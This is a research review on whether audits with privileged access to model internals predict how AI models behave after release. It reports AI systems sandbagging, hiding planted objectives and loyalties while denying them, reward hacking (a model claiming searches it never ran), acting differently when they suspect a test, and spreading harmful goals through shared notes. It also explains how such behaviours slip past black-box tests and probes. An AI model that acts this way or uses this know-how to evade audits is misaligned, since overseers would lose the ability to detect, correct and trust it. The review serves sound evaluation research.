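# Predictive validity of AI audits with privileged access to model internals

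## What it means for an audit to predict behaviour, and what access adds

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI model, or of the company that builds it, to find out what risks the model carries. Developers run their own audits before releasing a model, and some let outside organisations run audits too. Most outsiders can only send the model requests and read its replies. Developers, and recently a few outsiders, can also inspect the numbers that make up the model, the private reasoning it writes before it answers, and the records of its training. This inspection takes staff time and puts trade secrets at risk. One reason to do it anyway is the expectation that an auditor who sees more before release can better predict how the model will behave afterwards.

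It is unclear whether audits predict behaviour at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research by an international panel of experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark scores do not reliably predict what a model does in real use. Some error-prone models have scored about as well as more reliable ones. It is also unclear whether deeper access narrows this gap, but psychologists have already developed most of the concepts needed to frame the question.

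### Validity in psychological testing and in AI audits

Suppose an employer gives job applicants a reasoning test, hires some of them, and a year later asks supervisors to rate their work. The ratings are the criterion, which is the later outcome used to judge the test. Predictive validity is how well the earlier measurement matches that outcome. The employer could instead test current employees and compare their scores with their current ratings. This comparison measures concurrent validity, which is quicker to establish but does not show that the test predicts later performance.

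Incremental validity is how much a new source of evidence improves a prediction over what was already available. Statisticians usually measure it by fitting two equations. In hiring, for example, one equation might predict job performance ratings from an interview alone, and the other from the interview and a test score. The difference in fit is the test's contribution. A test can predict job performance quite well and still have no incremental validity if the interview already provided the same information.

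In an AI audit, the measurement might be the share of deceptive replies in a set of test conversations, or a reading taken from inside the model. The criterion is the model's behaviour after release, such as the number of deceptive replies per 100,000 in real use. The incremental validity of privileged access (any access beyond what an ordinary user has) is how much it improves the forecast over an audit limited to inputs and outputs. An experiment that takes both the internal reading and the behaviour from the same laboratory test gives only concurrent validity, as when an employer tests present staff.

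The criterion is hard to obtain. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures, and about how often a system was in a position to fail, may be unrecoverable unless someone collects it from the first day of deployment. Someone must also decide which replies count as misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used another language model to decide this, so their "real" rates come from an imperfect instrument. The criterion also exists only for models that developers release, just as employers never see the work of applicants they turned away. If a developer repairs a fault that an audit uncovered before release, the forecast will look wrong even though the audit did its job.

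### Kinds of access

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. As the model processes text, it computes temporary numbers called activations. Gradients measure how much a result would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen examples.

The usual classification of access comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a developer built and deployed the model. The last two rows of the table are additions, because their scheme does not list those kinds of access separately.

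| Kind of access | What the auditor can do | Who typically has it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Any user after release; invited testers before it |
| Grey-box | See some internal quantities, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Developers; few outsiders |
| White-box | Read and alter weights and activations, compute gradients, fine-tune the model | Developers; few outsiders; anyone, if the developer publishes the weights |
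| Outside-the-box | Read code, documentation, training data, internal test results and deployment details | Developers; a few outside teams, in part |
| Raw chain of thought | Read the model's full written reasoning | Developers; some outside testers |
| Production data | Read records of real use | Developers |

White-box access makes possible two techniques that are common in this field. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as deception. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a common form of steering, in which the auditor adds a fixed direction to the activations, such as one that makes the model more cautious, and measures how the outputs change. The auditor doesn't need a copy of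 the weights to do this. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets auditors run any analysis they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Training records are the most interesting part of outside-the-box access for prediction. They include checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the training data, and the tasks, rewards and transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Reinforcement learning records can show reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what the developer intended. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

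The chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts, and developers often hide the raw text from users. It is hard to classify as a form of access, because an auditor who reads it sees the model's output, not its internals. For this reason, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class raw reasoning as black-box access, along with checkpoints and versions of the model without safety training. But ordinary users can't get any of these, so a comparison between privileged and ordinary auditors should count them as privileged access.

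Production data can help make a forecast before a model's release and supply the criterion for checking it afterwards. Before release, a developer can use conversations recorded with an older model to test its successor by resampling, which means rerunning a model from a fixed point in a recorded conversation. Williams and colleagues' method, deployment simulation, does this on a large scale. It uses the unreleased model to regenerate the next reply in past real conversations and counts how often that model misbehaves.

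Papers define these categories differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues say it requires at least de facto white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access, but Casper and colleagues would class them as outside-the-box access. Readers therefore have to check what the auditors could do in any "white-box audit".

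Few outside evaluators get the kinds of access listed lower in the table. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most had only black-box access through a programming interface in December 2025. Invited testers get somewhat more. *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists early checkpoints, selected internal results and models with fewer safeguards among the things that OpenAI gave testers for GPT-5. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a non-profit evaluator, describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models with the raw chains of thought.

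Access widened again that autumn. Six METR staff now work at Anthropic with roughly the same system access as the company's own risk assessors, though Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that they cannot see customer data or model architecture. In November, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company's list of what they may see, as each assessment requires, includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and is quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The outsiders with the deepest access at Anthropic still lack the customer records they would need to check for themselves whether a forecast of behaviour after release was correct.

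### Detection, prediction and the gain over a cheaper audit

The statement that access makes audits more predictive runs together three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that access helps an auditor find something in the laboratory. Researchers can test this cleanly with planted behaviour, a hidden tendency that they train into a model, because they know what the auditor should find. However, they score auditors only on finding that tendency, so the score doesn't measure whether an audit predicts later behaviour in real use.

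Another claim is that a laboratory result holds in real use. A probe may detect deception well in test dialogues but fail on real customers' conversations, or it may work but the model rarely has reason to deceive anyone. Only observation after release can determine whether the result holds.

The remaining claim is that privileged access gives a better forecast than black-box testing. Measuring that gain requires two audits of the same model, one with privileged access and one without, by teams with equal time and skill. Such pairs are rare in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes assurance levels that vary both access and time. Audits at the lowest level have black-box access and typically last a few weeks, while those at the third have white-box access and last several years. Existing audits also differ in length. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week,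 according to Charnock and colleagues, whereas Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people would spend four months inside OpenAI. If the longer engagement finds more, access may be only part of the reason. Such a comparison should treat model access, information and time as separate dimensions, as Charnock and colleagues do.

### Where test and use come apart

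Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a model is tested and those in which it is used. It is the main reason to doubt that laboratory results carry over, and it has several sources.

Users differ from testers and make different requests. Test writers favour hard or adversarial cases because those reveal failures quickly, while most real traffic is mundane. Williams and colleagues note that real traffic also shifts with new applications, world events and the seasons.

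Tools and surroundings matter most for agents, which are models that act by editing files, running programs or sending requests over a network. An agent's next action depends on what those files and services return, and a test environment reproduces them only in part. Testing an unreleased model on live systems would be more realistic, but it could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Tlaie and Farrell make the more general point that the same model can behave very differently in different applications.

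A model's behaviour also depends on its safeguards and its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's request. Auditors often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, or test a version without safety training, to learn the worst the model could do. This is a sensible way to find an upper bound on capability, but the result is little help in predicting how often the released product will misbehave. The software around a model can also change its performance considerably, even when the model itself stays the same.

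A model may also show evaluation awareness, which is the ability to tell that it is being tested, or a stated suspicion that it is. Williams and colleagues measure this by asking a separate copy of the model to classify a transcript as test or real use, by searching the chain of thought for explicit remarks about being in an alignment test, and by searching it for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process. These measures can disagree, since a model may be able to spot a test without writing that it has. If awareness alters the model's behaviour, it creates a shift between testing and real use. In experiments, some models have underperformed during evaluations, a pattern known as sandbagging.

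Finally, the system changes after the audit. The version that outside evaluators receive may differ from the one the developer releases a few weeks later, and developers keep updating models without inviting the evaluators back. Release notes do not solve this problem. In the deployment that *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examines, an agent's performance changed even outside the recorded releases. Changes in who reviewed the agent's work also affected the measurements, hiding a real improvement until the analysis adjusted for them.

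*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, partly because the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is true for the particular system and queries tested, but the guarantee does not extend to other queries, a different system prompt or a later version of the system.

### How to score a forecast

Williams and colleagues use measures that suit any forecast of how often a model will misbehave. The simplest is directional accuracy, the share of misbehaviours for which the forecast correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall compared with the previous model. They report it separately for rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which makes sense because the direction of a very small change is mostly noise.

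Rate error is the factor by which a forecast rate *f* differs from the realised rate *r*. It is the larger of *f*/*r* and *r*/*f*, so a perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasts of half or double the realised rate both score 2. The ratio is undefined if either count is zero, so Williams and colleagues replace a raw rate of *K* cases in *N* replies with (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1).

Correlation shows whether the misbehaviours with high forecast rates also had high realised rates. Rates can range from a few to several hundred per 100,000 replies, so the calculation uses their logarithms. Otherwise, the most common misbehaviour would determine the result.

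Williams and colleagues used a fourth measure, negative log-likelihood, for their hypothesis tests. It reflects how improbable the observed count would be if the forecast were true. Apart from a term that is the same for every forecast, it equals −[*K* ln *f* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *f*)], and lower is better. In samples of equal size, being wrong by the same factor raises the score more for a common misbehaviour than for a rare one.

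A hypothetical example shows how the first three measures work. A developer is about to replace an old model, and two teams forecast how often the new model will misbehave per 100,000 replies. One team has only black-box access, while the other can also read the model's activations and reasoning.

| Misbehaviour | Old model | Black-box forecast | Privileged forecast | New model after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
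| Flattering the user | 400 | 600 | 200 | 300 |
| Claiming a search it never ran | 40 | 60 | 80 | 120 |
| Insulting the user | 20 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Deleting files without permission | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

A third forecast costs nothing: assume that the new model will behave exactly like the old one.

| Forecast | Directions right | Median rate error | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 1 of 4 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
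| Privileged | 3 of 4 | 1.5 | 0.93 |
| No change | none made | 2.0 | 0.90 |

Access has incremental validity in this case, since it cuts the median error from 2.5 to 1.5. But the black-box audit did worse than a forecast of no change, so part of that gain reflects a weak baseline. Compared with the no-change forecast, access cuts the error only from 2.0 to 1.5. The correlations are similar for all three forecasts. Flattery is far more common than file deletion in both models, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome, even if it gets most of the directions of change wrong. Both teams also predicted that file deletion, arguably the gravest item, would become rarer, and were off by a factor of four. If each team tested 100,000 replies, its forecast for file deletion was based on two observed cases.

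## Why access to internals might improve prediction, and why it might not

Black-box tests miss some failures, and there are good reasons to think that access to a model's internals helps auditors find more of them. The argument that access also improves prediction assumes that what auditors find shows how the model will behave after release, and the support for this assumption is much weaker.

### What access lets an auditor do

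Casper and colleagues describe three advantages. The first is a stronger search for inputs that make the model fail, because the auditor can follow gradients towards a failure instead of guessing. This works very well on images. It is harder on text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, but an auditor can alter the activations directly. This is less useful for prediction, because there may be no text a user could type that would produce the altered activations. The advantage over black-box search is also smaller for language models. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive, and that some of the best attacks on closed models came from searches on models with published weights.

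Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a few examples undid a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning a model, like testing it with the filters switched off, helps show the worst it could do, but doesn't show how often it will misbehave.

Access also provides evidence that does not depend on the model's own explanations, which often misrepresent how it reached an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can find cases of pandering but cannot rule it out. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor would have better evidence that the model does not pander. But a capable model probably represents the user's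 stated politics whether or not it panders, so this test would often be inconclusive.

Cen and Alur argue in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that black-box access is often sufficient. An auditor can crash-test a car without inspecting every component, and the crash test measures the outcome that matters. An auditor who examines a model's internals must still infer its behaviour from them. But a model faces far more varied conditions than a car does, so tests cover a smaller share of them.

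### The argument from evaluation awareness

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for access to internals because evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, is on the rise. An auditor who sees only the model's answers cannot detect this suspicion, and one who reads the chain of thought will miss it when it is not written down. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, the suspicion appeared in the model's text in 0.8% of cases, while internal measurements showed signs of it in 6.5%.

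Apollo Research also cites an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of the model o3. Removing its remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and any steering the developer uses to make the model less aware of tests.

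This is good evidence that black-box results can be too favourable. However, none of these figures compares a corrected test result with the model's behaviour after release. The 24.2% comes from the same artificial scenarios as the 13.2%, so it could be further than the 13.2% from the rate in real use. The o3 experiment required access to the model's written reasoning, not to its weights or activations. Apollo Research conducts evaluations of this kind for developers, so it stands to benefit from wider access.

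### Internal readings depend on the test inputs

Distribution shift can still affect an audit that looks inside the model. The weights are the same in testing and in use unless the developer updates them, but most internal methods read activations, which the model computes anew for each input. An auditor who runs a probe on 10,000 test prompts gets readings only from the test distribution. If none of those prompts triggers the failure, the probe may have nothing to detect.

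*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses a model that behaves safely unless its input contains a trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one in 100,000 test prompts but in 10% of real conversations, and the model always fails when it appears. An auditor who tries 10,000 test prompts has about a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger. Srivastava proves a lower bound on the error of any failure rate estimated from such a test. In this example, the estimate must be wrong by at least 2.3 percentage points on average, either for this model or for a safe model that behaves identically when the trigger is absent. This is a worst case, and Srivastava notes that it does not show that ordinary models have such triggers.

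A probe can get round this limit, but Srivastava's proof assumes that the auditor can run it on samples from real use and knows how accurate it is. If the probe flags a share *q* of real conversations, the true share containing the trigger is

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*),

where *s* is the share of triggered conversations that the probe flags and *a* is its false alarm rate on the others. For example, a probe with *s* = 90% and *a* = 1% that flags 2% of conversations implies a true rate of about 1.1%. If the false alarm rate in real use is 2% instead, the same reading implies a true rate of zero. An auditor who knows the probe's accuracy only from laboratory data could not tell these cases apart.

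An analysis of the weights would not depend on a sample of inputs. Casper and colleagues suggest that a thorough understanding of a model's mechanisms could predict its behaviour over broad classes of inputs, but researchers have managed this only for simple tasks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that such analysis also has a limit in principle, because someone who controls the randomness in training can hide a behaviour even from an inspector with a complete description of the model.

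### Underspecification

Models that do equally well on a test can behave differently in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data, which is similar to the training data but not used in training. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict how it would compare with the others on the altered ones.

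The same problem appeared in a medical system. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten versions of a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. The versions differed more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

Underspecification is a reason to look inside a model, because models with equal scores can work differently internally. But it also limits what auditors can learn from training records. Cen and Alur note that the same training data, or the same procedure, can produce models that behave differently, so neither determines how a particular model will behave. An auditor who examines the finished weights avoids this problem but still has to know which internal differences matter. D'Amour and colleagues found differences between models by running them on new kinds of input, which requires only black-box access.

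### Three conditions for a valid forecast

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions that a safety test must meet to support a claim about deployment. Access to model internals helps meet some of these conditions more than others.

| Condition | What it requires | What access can add |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical sufficiency | Enough trials to distinguish a real difference from chance | More efficient searches, and fine-tuned models for checking that a test works |
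| Distributional validity | Test inputs that represent real use | Production data; weights and activations alone do not help |
| Structural generalisation | Good results that reflect a general property of the model, not learned responses to particular prompts | Possible evidence of how the model represents a request |

In work on statistical sufficiency, Kaur shows that a powerful search is not necessarily informative. In Kaur's example, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, that failure provides about as much evidence that the model is acceptable as 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark. But if the attack succeeds against 90% of both groups, its failure provides no evidence either way. White-box attacks therefore help only if their success rates differ between unsafe and acceptable models.

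To measure how often an attack succeeds against unsafe models, auditors need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Auditors who can fine-tune a model could make one, but it may mislead them if only the model under audit recognises the test.

Access to internals helps least with distributional validity. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. Checking this would require records of such attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection.

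The case for internals is better on structural generalisation. A model may refuse a dangerous request in the present tense but comply with the same request in the past tense. Black-box auditors cannot try every rewording. Internal evidence that the model treats different wordings as the same request would give some reason to expect the same response to a new wording.

### What a clean test can establish

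Suppose a developer runs 100,000 independent trials, all representative of real use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^100,000. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.00003, or 0.003%.

At that rate, 10 million conversations would contain about 300 failures on average. The developer would need about 30 million clean trials to get that figure down to one.

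The trials are also rarely independent, because test writers often produce many versions of the same prompt. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, which cuts the effective sample size roughly in half. The number of possible failures then rises from 300 to roughly 570.

Unrepresentative trials are a much bigger problem. Suppose the model always fails when a user gives it access to a bank account, which happens in one in a million test conversations but one in a thousand real ones. The developer has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 100,000 trials, yet 10 million real conversations would contain about 10,000 failures, more than 30 times the supposed limit. The calculation was correct for the test distribution, but it sets no limit on failures in real use unless the developer knows something about how the two distributions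 are related.

One possible link between testing and use is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of conversations. The failure rate in use can exceed the rate in testing by at most this distance. But even a distance of 0.1% raises the limit from 300 failures to about 10,300. A developer would have to know that the test matches real use to within a few thousandths of a percent for the original figure to mean much.

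Access can reduce the number of trials needed. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often small models would produce a particular word or word fragment, with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to work. Their best methods used gradients to search for inputs that produced the rare output, then corrected for the search by giving those inputs less weight. An input drawn 1,000 times more often than it would normally occur counted as a thousandth of a case. These methods beat an alternative that extrapolated from activations, and both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling.

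The correction requires the auditor to know how likely each input was. Wu and Hilton could calculate this because they built their inputs from randomly chosen words. Nobody can write down the probability of every real conversation, although a model of production data might approximate it. The methods are also far from commercial use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) still used small models. It reports that searches for the rarest outputs often find nothing and return an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu's method avoids searching through text, but its estimates can be wrong if the assumed distribution of activations differs from the real one.

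Some of this gain may be available without internals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured the probability that each query produces a harmful behaviour. The highest probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, which allowed forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the study tested. An auditor can estimate such a probability by sending the same query repeatedly.

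### Changes after release

Even a perfect audit before release might not predict later behaviour, because a model's motivations could change during deployment without any change to its weights. AI agents read shared code, stored notes and web pages, some written by other copies of the same model. If one copy adopts a harmful goal during an unusual task, it could spread the goal to others through this material, deliberately or not. A possible but crude precedent is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X.

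No audit before release can observe such a change, even with access to internals, because the material that causes it does not exist yet. Auditors could plant harmful notes in a model's memory and see whether it adopts the goals in them. This would show how susceptible the model is, but not whether it will encounter such notes after release.

Auditors could respond by repeating the audit during deployment. Each audit then has to predict behaviour only until the next one, and it can include the notes and files that the agents have built up. Cen and Alur argue that black-box audits suit continual use because they are cheap and do not need redesigning when the model changes. But auditors would need production data to reproduce what the agents have been reading. They would also have to repeat the audit faster than a harmful goal could spread, and that speed is hard to know in advance.

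## Experiments in which auditors search for planted behaviour

Researchers can score an audit against a known answer by planting a behaviour in the model. In an auditing game, they give the model to auditors who do not know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors identify it. If some auditors have more access than others, the difference in their success rates suggests how much the extra access helps.

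Tools that read a model's internals often help auditors in these games, but the best black-box methods have usually done better so far. Fine-tuning and access to training data look more promising, though the evidence comes from a few small experiments.

### How an auditing game works

Researchers choose a behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and fine-tune an ordinary model to show it. They train the model on example conversations in which the assistant behaves this way, or on invented documents, such as fictional test reports, that describe the model as having the behaviour. The trained models often admit to the behaviour when asked, so researchers usually add training that teaches them to deny it. They then check that the model still shows the behaviour in the intended situations.

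The auditors may be people or AI agents. A human team cannot play again once it knows the answer, whereas an agent can repeat the same audit many times. Several techniques come up in most of the games:

| Technique | What the auditor does | Usual classification |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue | Black-box |
| User persona sampling | Has the model write the user's next message instead of its own | Black-box |
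| Text completion | Gives the model raw text to continue, without the chat format | Black-box |
| Sparse autoencoder | Breaks activations down into many separate features, each with a short description | White-box |
| Logit lens | Translates activations from partway through the computation into likely next words | White-box |
| Activation oracle | Questions a second model that can interpret activations | White-box |

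The first three techniques require control over the model's side of the conversation or the format of the text, which ordinary chatbot users don't have. An auditor who can use them therefore has slightly privileged access, even though researchers call the techniques black-box.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model to produce whatever would score highly with a reward model, a program that grades a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

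One would expect this result if access helps, but four teams are too few to rule out differences in skill or luck. The fourth team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so we cannot tell from its failure which of them mattered. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting sparse autoencoder features, but the teams also used several other techniques. The experiment also introduced user persona sampling, which became one of the strongest black-box methods in later games.

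### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test with an AI agent as the auditor. It uses 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta has published, and covers 14 behaviours, including inventing citations, opposing AI regulation and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it (conversations or documents) and two ways of teaching the model to deny it. The milder denial training used only examples of successful denials, while the stricter version also used admissions as examples of what to avoid.

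The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run it could chat with the target model and usually had one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of target model and tool 16 times, or 896 runs per tool.

| What the auditor had | Runs in which it identified the behaviour |
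|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated black-box auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a varied batch of inputs, ran them all and returned the results to the auditor. The helper accounts for the whole gain, since the same techniques without it did no better than ordinary chat. When the auditor had to run text completion without the helper, it never did so in two thirds of the runs.

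The white-box tools gave mixed results. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little on average. Activation oracles did better, as did steering the model towards admitting its behaviour, and each of these beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The average effect of the five white-box tools depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target:

| How the behaviour was planted | Denial training | White-box tools compared with ordinary chat |
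|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point different |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stricter | 3.8 points worse |

On the hardest models, which learned the behaviour from conversations and had strict denial training, no black-box or white-box tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

A tool can make an audit worse by supplying misleading evidence. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor spent time investigating them. In other runs the evidence was good but the auditor did not make good use of it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles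 and code.

The white-box tools were also at a disadvantage because Sheshadri and colleagues took the readings for the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle from 50 general prompts, whereas the helper model could write new inputs to follow up the auditor's suspicions. A behaviour that appears only in a narrow situation may leave little trace in readings from general prompts. This could be why no white-box tool helped to find the bias towards Anthropic's researchers. User persona sampling with the helper exposed the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder denial training, because the helper wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

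On one model that opposed AI regulation, auditors found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and 8 with the sparse autoencoder, but 15 with each of two black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model and 11 others to develop their tools, so the improvement over ordinary chat may be larger than it would be on an unfamiliar model.

AuditBench is therefore good evidence that an AI auditor of modest ability should spend its effort on varied prompting before it reads activations. It is weaker evidence about what an expert team or a much stronger auditing agent could do with the same internals.

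### Secrets and loyalties

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking on a simpler task. They trained one set of models to know a secret word, another to follow a coded instruction, and a third to answer as if they knew the user's gender. All the models denied having this knowledge. The auditor was a small language model that was told what kind of secret to look for and was shown one exchange plus the output of one technique.

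Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Readings from the original model, before the secret was trained in, generally did not help, so the tools were detecting the secret rather than just making the auditor better at guessing. But when the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and user persona sampling exposed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, and white-box tools were less successful. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without retrieving it, in which case its activations may contain little sign of it. The secret word was hard to extract with any technique.

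Black-box methods failed almost completely in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only in conversations with certain users. The models did this in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, and almost never in similar conversations about other politicians.

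Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box techniques, with 30 replies for each technique and model, and gave the auditor increasing amounts of information. Detection was 0% when the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, and still 0% when the auditor also knew which situations triggered the behaviour. When the auditor instead knew the politician's name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of replies from one model, and most techniques did much worse. An auditor who does not know the name would have to test many politicians in many situations.

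Training data gave a better lead. Lamerton and Roger had a language model read 100 random conversations from each training set and rate how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data came from the planted set, seven conversations received the highest rating, and five of them were planted. At 3.125%, three received the highest rating, and one was planted. These numbers are small, but an auditor could learn which politician to investigate from even one planted conversation.

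The method depends on planted examples being fairly common. If only one conversation in 1,000 were planted, a random sample of 100 would miss them all about 90% of the time. An attacker could also write examples that look harmless. Lamerton and Roger did not test any white-box techniques, so their results show that black-box audits can fail but not that access to activations would have fixed the problem.

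### Sandbagging and the value of fine-tuning

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, organised a game about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging. Each team had three or four people. Two models hid abilities that the red team could unlock with a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

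In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging. It also declared that Cedar, a sandbagging model, was the only one fit to deploy. The team may have overstated its confidence because the rules rewarded firm answers.

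One of the honest models was a small one that the red team had padded to look much larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that apparent size and took its ordinary mistakes for sandbagging. An auditor in a real evaluation could make the same error, since nobody knows in advance how well a new model should perform.

The probes gave clear and correct signs of deception in Cedar, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on them. It had some reason for caution. The probes also reacted to double negatives, and their readings on one honest model were too high because the team had compared them with too small a set of ordinary conversations. The blue team had no good way to find out within the game when to believe the probes.

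In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question raised its scores sharply, so the team changed its verdict on Cedar to sandbagging. The team also correctly cleared one honest model but dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of the other sandbagging model, so its total rose only from one correct verdict to two. The team had run out of time to fine-tune that model on the one task where it was sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues did this afterwards, the model's score rose by about 35 points, compared with 13 points from the password.

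Fine-tuning was better at restoring hidden abilities than at detecting whether a model had hidden them, because it sometimes improved honest models too. The game had no team limited to black-box access, although it is sometimes cited as evidence that such access is not enough. The second phase gave the same people more time as well as more access.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for a suspected behaviour by training a model on obvious examples of it while letting only a small share of the model's adjustable parameters change, typically 3–25%. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it more easily than one that does not. In their main experiment, this test distinguished five models with planted behaviours from matched models without them, which ten black-box attacks failed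 to do. It also separated seven AuditBench models from the original model, even though the training examples were related to the planted behaviours but did not show them directly.

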